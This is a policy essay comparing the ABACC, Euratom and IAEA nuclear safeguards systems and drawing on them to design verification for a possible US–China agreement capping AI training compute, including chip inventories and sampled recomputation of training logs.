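The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The rules aren't legally binding, but members are expected to follow them. In June 2011 the group tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two kinds that can produce material for weapons.

Under the new rule, a buyer needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The drafters added an exception under which a country may also qualify if, "pending this", it is carrying out safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting and control approved by the IAEA's Board. The text names no country, but in practice the exception was for Argentina and Brazil, because the countries covered by Euratom, the European regional system, already had Protocols.

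NTI describes the result as recognition of the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative" to the Additional Protocol. The words "pending this" suggest a weaker status, a temporary substitute for a country that will eventually sign. But the rule sets no deadline, and fifteen years later neither country has signed and the exception still applies, so the two readings differ little in practice.

The exception is also poor evidence that outsiders independently judged ABACC to be good enough. Argentina and Brazil were both members of the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded it. The other members may have accepted the exception because they trusted ABACC, or only because they wanted to get a rule adopted.

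The following year, Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich criticised the exception in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (2012). All three had worked on nuclear controls for the American or Australian government, and Carlson had run Australia's safeguards office for two decades. They called ABACC's inspections "a strict model" but objected that the suppliers had treated membership of ABACC as a substitute for a Protocol, when the two serve different purposes.

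Their complaint is hard to answer for this trade. A country that buys a centrifuge plant also gains people who know how to run centrifuges and perhaps how to build them. The greater danger is that it will build another plant elsewhere, rather than misuse the one it bought, which inspectors will visit. ABACC is weakest against that danger, so it would be the wrong safeguard for an exporter to rely on alone.

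Argentina and Brazil could reply that the rule was meant to keep sensitive technology away from countries that might misuse it. They had already developed enrichment by themselves, so refusing to sell them centrifuges would not have removed their ability to build them. They had also accepted inspection of all their nuclear material by two bodies, one of them staffed by their neighbour. It would have been odd to rank them below a country with a new Protocol, little nuclear experience and an unfinished IAEA evaluation.

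The suppliers also have a practical defence. Their earlier guidelines asked exporters only to show restraint with such technology. If Argentina and Brazil would not sign a Protocol and could not be outvoted, the suppliers could either accept one exception and require a Protocol of everybody else, or have no Protocol condition at all.

The suppliers probably made a reasonable bargain, but we can learn little from it about whether two inspectorates can replace wider access. Jonas and colleagues are right on that narrower point, because the rule gave ABACC no new power to look for undeclared sites.

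### The older pair: Euratom and the IAEA

ABACC (2025) counts two regional safeguards systems in the world, its own and Euratom's (the European Atomic Energy Community). Six countries founded Euratom in 1957, the year the IAEA also began. It now covers the 27 members of the European Union, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, runs its inspections from Luxembourg.

ABACC's basic task is to check that neither of its members makes nuclear weapons, whereas Euratom's is to check that users of nuclear material do with it what they declared they would. France is a member of Euratom and has nuclear weapons, so the Euratom treaty exempts material meant for defence.

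| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 | 27 |
| Who runs it | A four-member Commission, two from each government | The European Commission |
| Inspectors | About 100, who mostly have other jobs | Permanent European officials |
| Reports from plants | Through the national authority | Directly from the operator |
| Action against an offender | It informs the two governments | It can punish the company |
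| Additional Protocols | None | All members |

The largest difference is in legal powers. ABACC can only write to the two governments about a company's violation, whereas Euratom's rules bind companies directly. With no national authority in between, fewer officials can alter a report on its way. If somebody refuses to admit an inspector, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order. It can also withdraw a company's nuclear material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it imposed outside management on a fuel factory at Lingen, in Germany, which had sent nuclear material to the United States without declaring it.

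Permanent staff give Euratom another advantage. A full-time inspector gets more practice than one who spends ten days a year at the plants, and doesn't have to return to a job at a nuclear institute that may itself be under inspection. Euratom's size also helps. A German or Spanish government that wanted the inspectors to overlook something would have to influence an institution in which 26 other countries have a say, whereas in ABACC it would be enough for Argentina and Brazil to agree.

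ABACC's cross-inspection rule is one protection that Euratom lacks. Euratom's inspectors serve primarily as European officials and don't represent a rival state's interests. It is hard to say whether this makes them less suspicious of the states they inspect.

#### Dividing the work before and after 1992

Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973, and it entered into force in 1977. By then Euratom had been inspecting their plants for well over a decade, and its members didn't want a second group of inspectors repeating the same work. But the IAEA couldn't just endorse what a group of allies reported about themselves.

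The IAEA and Euratom settled on an uneasy compromise. At many plants, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's inspectors at work. At plants that handled loose uranium or plutonium, where mistakes matter more, they formed joint teams. Neither method was very satisfactory. An observer could watch a colleague weigh a drum but couldn't tell whether the scale was accurate. Joint teams could check more, but they often used two inspectors for work that needed only one.

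In April 1992 the IAEA and the European Commission agreed on a "new partnership approach". The IAEA had a tight budget and, after Iraq, wanted to spend less effort on well-inspected countries like Germany. Under the approach, one inspector did each task wherever possible, and the two bodies shared equipment, laboratory work and training. Each kept the right to repeat enough of the other's checks to reach its own conclusion. The IAEA's inspection effort in those countries then fell sharply.

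If both teams measured all 60 drums in a store, they would make 120 measurements. Under the partnership approach, each team might measure 30 and repeat five of the other's, for a total of 70. This saves a lot of work but requires each team to place a lot of trust in the other. If a dishonest inspector had passed three bad drums among his 30, the other team would have a 43 percent chance of picking at least one of them if it repeated five measurements at random, and a 72 percent chance if it repeated ten.

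The repeated checks therefore keep the second conclusion separate. A body that repeats none of its partner's measurements is signing for work it hasn't checked, even if it is formally independent. The same applies to ABACC and the IAEA, whose agreement predates the European reform by four months and already provided for joint work wherever feasible. The richer and better-staffed Europeans adopted joint work for much the same reason, so it isn't a sign that the South Americans were lax.

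#### A strong regional inspectorate with Additional Protocols as well

Euratom's members accepted Additional Protocols anyway. The Protocols for the countries without nuclear weapons entered into force together in 2004, and later members joined the Protocols. In 2023 the IAEA drew its broader conclusion for 25 of the Union's 27 members. The exceptions were France, which falls under different rules because it has nuclear weapons, and Cyprus, which the IAEA was still evaluating.

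The comparison with Euratom is the most damaging one for the Argentine and Brazilian position. If a regional inspectorate could replace wider access, Euratom would have a stronger claim than ABACC, because it has permanent staff, receives reports directly from operators and has the power to punish. Yet the European Union does not claim that Euratom can replace wider access, and its statement of June 2026 described a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol as the current standard of verification.

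European governments had other reasons to sign. Several sell nuclear technology and want their customers to accept Protocols, which would be harder to ask for if they had refused one themselves. They also had no new navy-developed centrifuge design to protect from competitors, or at least had lived with inspectors around their centrifuges for decades. The European example shows that two inspectorates and a Protocol are compatible, and that the countries with the longest experience of two inspectorates still saw a use for a Protocol. It doesn't prove that Brazil would lose nothing by signing.

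### Proposals to copy ABACC

ABACC's supporters have recommended it as a model for other regions for years. In November 2011 it sent a speaker to a forum on lessons for the Middle East from existing nuclear-weapon-free zones. Brazil's ambassador told the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that ABACC could be a model for such zones in the Middle East and elsewhere, and ABACC made the same suggestion in 2018 (NTI). Others have suggested a similar arrangement for India and Pakistan, and for the two Koreas.

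No other region has adopted the model. Korea came closest, at about the time ABACC began. In a joint declaration of January 1992, North and South Korea renounced nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing, and promised to inspect each other. The joint commission they set up to work out the details met repeatedly but never agreed on the rules, and no inspection took place. This was partly because the South wanted short-notice inspections of sites it chose, which the North refused. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the IAEA did not apply safeguards there in 2023. South Korea still talks to ABACC, but about technical projects. Its nuclear control institute held its eleventh yearly meeting with ABACC in 2014.

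India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's facilities. Argentina and Brazil also began with lists but then sent inspectors to check them, which India and Pakistan have never done. India and Pakistan now both have nuclear weapons and military plants that no foreign inspector may enter.

In the Middle East, the first obstacle is the number of countries. A cross-inspection rule is simple with two members, but Israel, Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia would have to decide who inspects whom. Israel has never confirmed its nuclear arsenal and has safeguards only on particular items. A system that covered all nuclear material would have to either make Israel reveal what it has or leave it out, and its neighbours would probably not accept either for long.

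In its 2025 statement, ABACC says regional systems have not spread because nobody has actively promoted them elsewhere. This can't be the full explanation, since ABACC and Brazil have repeatedly promoted theirs at conferences. Cost is also unlikely to be the obstacle, because ABACC is cheap to run.

The lack of similar conditions elsewhere explains more of why other countries haven't copied ABACC. Argentina and Brazil had settled their main quarrel before they began, and neither had a bomb to hide. North Korea had a secret to protect in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear arsenals. Such governments can't open their plants to a rival without giving up something they consider essential to their survival. Friendly neighbours with small civilian programmes could copy ABACC easily but have little reason to, because the IAEA already inspects them and an Additional Protocol would reassure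 outsiders more than a second inspectorate could.

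## What a US–China AI agreement could borrow

An agreement between the United States and China on artificial intelligence would raise practical questions that Argentina and Brazil also had to answer, such as who inspects and where the figures come from. Some of their answers would carry over, even though the United States and China look like poor candidates for copying ABACC because they are rivals with nuclear weapons.

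### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to almost nothing that an inspector could check. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement.

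Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He had earlier said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

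TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Monitoring would be very hard, because an inspector could watch an officer press a button to approve a strike, and a software update the next day could let the system strike without that approval.

Proposals for a verifiable agreement therefore concentrate on training. To train a model, a developer runs data through it on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation used in a training run and verify compliance by tracking chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification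 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives another possible rule, that developers stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level.

Chips matter because a large training run needs so many of them. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice (both figures are invented). One chip working for one day is a chip-day, and the cap in chip-days is

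10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

That is 30,000 chips for a little over three months, in a building that uses as much electricity as a small town, which a developer would struggle to hide.

No international inspectorate for AI exists, and proposals for one rarely draw on ABACC. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate the strongest precedents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several inspection regimes and finds significant limits in each as a model for AI. Work that does draw on ABACC applies it to other subjects, as CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation* does with mining. Some experts hesitate to copy ABACC's institutions at all, according to VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*. The comparison below deserves some extra caution because there is no specialist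 literature to test it against.

### Inspectors from the other side

A joint agency on ABACC's model would send American inspectors into Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors into American ones. Argentina's inspectors have a national interest in noticing a Brazilian weapon. American and Chinese inspectors would have at least as strong a motive to find violations, because they would be checking a competitor that their own government openly wants to beat.

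Finding suitable inspectors would be harder. ABACC borrows specialists from nuclear institutes and sends them home after each mission. Most of the equivalent AI specialists work for companies that compete with the ones they would inspect. A Chinese engineer who returned to a chip company after ten days in an American data centre would take useful knowledge back, perhaps without meaning to. The agency would probably need permanent staff, as Euratom has, and a rule against joining an AI developer soon after leaving. But the field changes so quickly that permanent inspectors would need constant retraining.

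Giving inspectors a narrow job would help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest groups of chips, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. If a host had tampered with 20 of 1,000 racks, inspectors who opened 100 at random would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20, and they wouldn't need to know anything about the model running on the chips.

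ABACC's governing Commission would be a bad model. It has equal numbers of members from each country and can't declare a breach without the vote of at least one member appointed by the accused government. Argentina and Brazil have never publicly tested this rule, but the United States and China very likely would. Their joint agency would do better to give its evidence to both governments and let each draw its own conclusion, without ever voting on whether a breach occurred.

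### An international verifier

A joint agency would offer other countries little protection if the United States and China colluded. The two share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else, and might both exceed the cap to do so. Trump has described them as the only leading players in the field, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Filling the IAEA's role would require a new body that neither government controls.

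Setting up an international inspection agency for AI could take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats such an agency as an eventual goal, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that AI develops faster than diplomats work, and that companies might capture whatever institution the diplomats create.

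A verifier for a US–China agreement would start with a serious handicap if only one side had helped to found it. Argentina and Brazil could both accept the IAEA partly because neither saw it as the other's creation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, have agreed to found the new body. It would probably have this handicap as a verifier, because China first proposed it and the United States is not among the founders named in the article.

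Expertise is another difficulty. An inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector has to be as capable as the developer to verify what an AI system can do. That is a good reason to give an international body simpler work first, such as counting chips and repeating somebody else's calculation. These tasks are much more like weighing plutonium than like judging whether a model could design a virus.

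### An inventory of chips and data centres

Argentina and Brazil gave themselves 45 days to exchange lists of their nuclear facilities. The United States and China could also start by exchanging lists, giving the location of each large data centre and the number and type of its chips. Baker thinks governments could accept this, since nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. By his rough estimate, inspecting the chips would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

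The Common System's accounts have a counterpart too. Suppose a data centre has 40,000 chips and the inspectors look at a period of 100 days:

| Entry | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available (40,000 × 100) | 4,000,000 |
| Training, according to the logs | − 3,000,000 |
| Answering customers' requests | − 600,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | − 300,000 |
| Computation unaccounted for | 100,000 |

The missing 100,000 chip-days are about 3 percent of the hypothetical cap, so the gap alone couldn't hide a forbidden run. The entry for serving customers is more worrying, because a developer could record secret training there. Inspectors might detect this because training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while answering customers mostly doesn't. But developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

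Past computation is also harder to detect than missing uranium. Uranium that goes missing in March still exists in June, and somebody may find it, but a chip that did forbidden work in March looks like any other chip in June. Inspectors would need continuous records, because a yearly stocktaking would show only that the chips were still there.

Export controls create a different obstacle, because a full list of China's chips would show Washington how well its controls were working and where to tighten them. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China would be foolish to hand over the list unless Washington promised how it would use it, and China might not believe that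 promise.

The controls also make the inventory harder to check. The IAEA can compare a foreign supplier's figures with the buyer's. Inspectors could check China's figures for imported chips against American exporters' records in the same way. But AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they can still buy while China builds up its own industry. For chips that China makes and uses at home, both figures would come from China, so inspectors would need access to the chip factories as well as the data centres.

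A list by territory would also miss computers that a company rents abroad. The November restrictions cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, and both national inventories could omit these. Each country would have to declare the computers its companies use as well as those on its territory.

### Recomputing a training log

ABACC and the IAEA draw separate conclusions from data they largely share. AI verifiers could work more independently, because anyone with enough chips can repeat a calculation.

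Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training so that they can restart after a fault. If they also log the data and settings used between one copy and the next, a verifier can load the earlier copy, repeat the calculation on its own chips and compare the result with the later copy. Baker cites work by Shavit suggesting that mechanisms on the chips could help verify training without exposing private information, though they need more development.

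Take an invented run of 50,000 logged segments. Each verifier picks 500 at random, one in a hundred, and recomputes them without making mistakes.

| Falsified segments | One verifier | Two verifiers, separate draws | Two verifiers, the same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 63% |
| 500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If 100 segments are falsified, each has a 99 percent chance of escaping one verifier's draw, so the chance that all of them escape is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. A second verifier that draws its own sample reduces this to 13 percent. As with the drums of uranium, checking the same 500 segments again would not improve the chance of detection.

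ABACC and the IAEA inspect the same drums so that the plant doesn't have to open nearly twice as many. That reason is weaker for a training log, because the developer has to store the data anyway and nobody has to stop a machine for a second verifier to look at different segments. Two separate draws of 500 segments would overlap by only about five, so the verifiers wouldn't need to coordinate, and each could keep its choice secret from the other.

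If the whole training run took 3 million chip-days, recomputing each verifier's 500 segments would take 30,000. A verifier with 300 chips would need 100 days and might finish after the developer had released the model. To avoid this, it would have to start during training or own a few thousand chips.

The ten segments in the first row of the table are only 600 chip-days of work, so that row is less alarming than it looks. Sampling is poor at finding a lie that small, but it is very good at finding a large one. The two governments would need to agree on a threshold, similar to the IAEA's significant quantity, below which hidden computation would not worry them. The verifiers could then work out how many segments to recompute.

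#### Rules for the verifiers

Most importantly, the developer should send a cryptographic fingerprint of every segment before anyone draws a sample. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the segment. If the developer learned which 500 segments were drawn before sending the fingerprints, it could leave those accurate and falsify others, and a verifier's chance of catching it would fall from 63 percent to zero.

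The fingerprints should also go directly from the data centre to each verifier. The IAEA receives most of its figures through ABACC. If a joint US–China agency passed on the logs in the same way, someone there could leave out a whole training run, and the international verifier wouldn't know there was a run to sample. With two direct channels, the verifiers could compare lists and notice any difference.

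Each verifier should use its own chips, preferably of more than one design. But different chips round numbers differently, and small differences can grow over a long calculation, so a segment may not match exactly even if the developer reported it honestly. The verifier has to allow some tolerance, and a developer could try to hide a small change inside it, much as a plant operator could hide diverted plutonium in ordinary measurement error. Identical chips would permit a tighter tolerance but could share a flaw. A sensible compromise would be to recompute most segments on the developer's type of chip and some on another.

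Both verifiers should also record their results before they talk, which ABACC and the IAEA don't have to do.

#### What could still mislead both

Even with all these precautions, one fault could deceive both verifiers:

| Shared element | How it could mislead both | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A hidden function leaves some work out of the usage records | Chips from different makers; taking a few apart |
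| Firmware, the basic software built into a device | One false update makes every chip report less work | Reading the firmware with separate equipment |
| Logs from the host | A true log omits a secret training run | Comparing the logs with total chip-days |
| Verification software | The same bug passes the same false segment | Two programs by different teams |

The most serious weakness is that the host supplies the logs. A developer could keep an accurate log of a permitted run while training a forbidden model on other chips, and both verifiers would recompute their 500 segments and find no errors. Only the inventory can show whether the log is complete, because recomputation checks only the work that was logged. But the chips would probably supply the usage figures for the inventory, so a flaw in their design or firmware could make that check unreliable too.

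A single flaw, for example in the verification software, could keep both verifiers from detecting a violation. If the chance of that were 10 percent, the 87 percent in the table would drop to 78 percent, and no amount of recomputing could raise it above 90 percent.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

At Resende, Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels and let inspectors check the uranium going in and out. An AI developer has more to lose from an inspection, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has a working model, while one who glimpses a centrifuge learns something about its design but still has to build one.

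The verifiers could therefore recompute each segment inside the developer's data centre, on machines that never leave, and take away only a yes or no for each one. Even a dishonest verifier who used the answers as a code could smuggle out almost nothing. Five hundred answers contain 500 bits, about as much information as 63 typed characters, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two trillion bytes.

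The developer would then suspect the verifier of hiding a transmitter in the machines, and the verifier would suspect the developer of tampering with them overnight. Seals and cameras would help against tampering, as they do at nuclear plants. To check for a transmitter, the verifier could deliver ten identical machines and let the developer choose nine to take apart. If the verifier had rigged one of the ten, the developer would have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

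Commercial secrecy has hindered inspections before. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. AI companies have at least as much reason to object. Baker accepts that methods for inspecting chips without exposing data still need research, but notes that states in nuclear agreements let foreign inspectors get physically close to sensitive information.

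### Disagreements and breaches

ABACC and the IAEA have a Liaison Committee for practical problems. The closest equivalent between the United States and China is the planned incident channel, but public statements don't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A committee for AI would have plenty to do, because recomputing produces false alarms. Suppose one honestly reported segment in a thousand falls outside the tolerance. A verifier that recomputes 500 segments has a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and two verifiers that draw their segments separately have a 63 percent chance between them. An agreement that treated every mismatch as a violation would not last long. The obvious first step is for the other verifier to recompute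 the segment on different hardware. If the result still didn't match, the committee could ask the developer for an explanation within a few days.

The Liaison Committee only has to meet once a year, which is far too infrequent for this work. The officials who now run the dialogue would also be a poor choice, because they hold it within the trade talks. A tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue just when one side needed an explanation for a strange result.

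The South American model has a strong last resort for a real breach. The IAEA's Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where neither Argentina nor Brazil has a veto. The United States and China each have one, so either could block any resolution against itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even the IAEA's findings lose legitimacy once they enter a process that the great powers dominate, and that in Iran's case the consequences took decades.

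The other South American remedy would still be available. If Brazil seriously breaks the Bilateral Agreement, Argentina can suspend or end it and say so publicly. This would be the main penalty between the United States and China, but it's crude, because ending the agreement also frees the cheater. Smaller penalties agreed in advance would be more useful. For instance, a confirmed false segment could automatically double the number of segments that both verifiers recompute. If a country refused to explain the false segment, the other could be entitled to suspend its own cap for a fixed period.

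### Where the comparison is weakest

Unlike Argentina and Brazil, the United States and China haven't settled their main quarrel. They are still competing for what an agreement would limit. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times (SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting remote computing, according to 世界新聞網's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*. Either government has little reason to accept a cap if it thinks it can win, and may accept one and cheat if it thinks it is losing.

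The Cold War offers a partial precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles despite their bitter rivalry. Baker notes that they started with intermediate-range missiles before applying inspections to the more important long-range ones. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that such bilateral agreements can break down in response to events like Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American and Soviet negotiators were also limiting weapons that both countries already had in great numbers, whereas neither the United States nor China thinks it has too much AI.

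Outsiders could put real pressure on Argentina and Brazil by withholding fuel and technology. No third country has comparable influence over the United States or China, which are larger and have nuclear weapons. An agreement between them would last only as long as both preferred it to the alternative, but the missile treaties worked for years under the same condition.

Copying is a deeper problem, and nuclear history helps little with it. Stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves the store 25 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place and the inventory unchanged, so both verifiers could pass a data centre while a copy ran on a military server. An agreement could limit the training of new models but could do little to control existing ones. The inventory would still be of some use, since a government needs a lot of chips to run thousands of copies of a large model at once, but it couldn't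 stop anyone from running a few.

The amount of uranium in a bomb hardly changes from one decade to the next, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the requirement halved every year, then after three years the cap of 10²⁶ would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ when the two governments signed. Baker suggests updating the threshold, and a liaison committee could do that without a new treaty. But each reduction would reopen negotiations, and any company halfway through a large training run would lobby against it.

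Private ownership is easier to deal with. A state company runs the plant at Resende, but private companies own most of the large American data centres. The owner of the chips may also rent them to a developer in another country. The law would have to require each company to keep records and admit inspectors. Euratom already binds companies directly, and chemical weapons inspectors visit private factories. But governments couldn't leave the record-keeping to the companies that rent out chips, because some developers own their own chips, a gap that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also identifies.

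### A trial with planted errors

The verifiers of an AI agreement could measure how often they miss the same violation, which ABACC and the IAEA can't do because they lack known violations to test against. False segments in a training log are harmless and easy to make, so a trial could include as many as the verifiers needed.

Suppose the organisers of a trial gave both verifiers the same 1,000 false segments, mixed with honest ones, and each verifier missed 100. If their failures were independent, about ten segments would get past both. If 60 did, the verifiers would have a shared weakness and could look for it, perhaps by swapping chips or software and repeating the test. The trial would cover only the tricks the organisers thought of, so American and Chinese experts should each prepare some of the false segments and try hard to fool both verifiers.

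*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for this kind of preparation before governments are worried enough to act on it. The trial would need only one data centre in each country, without a treaty or a cap on training. The developers could use an old model whose weights are already public, so neither side would risk revealing a secret.
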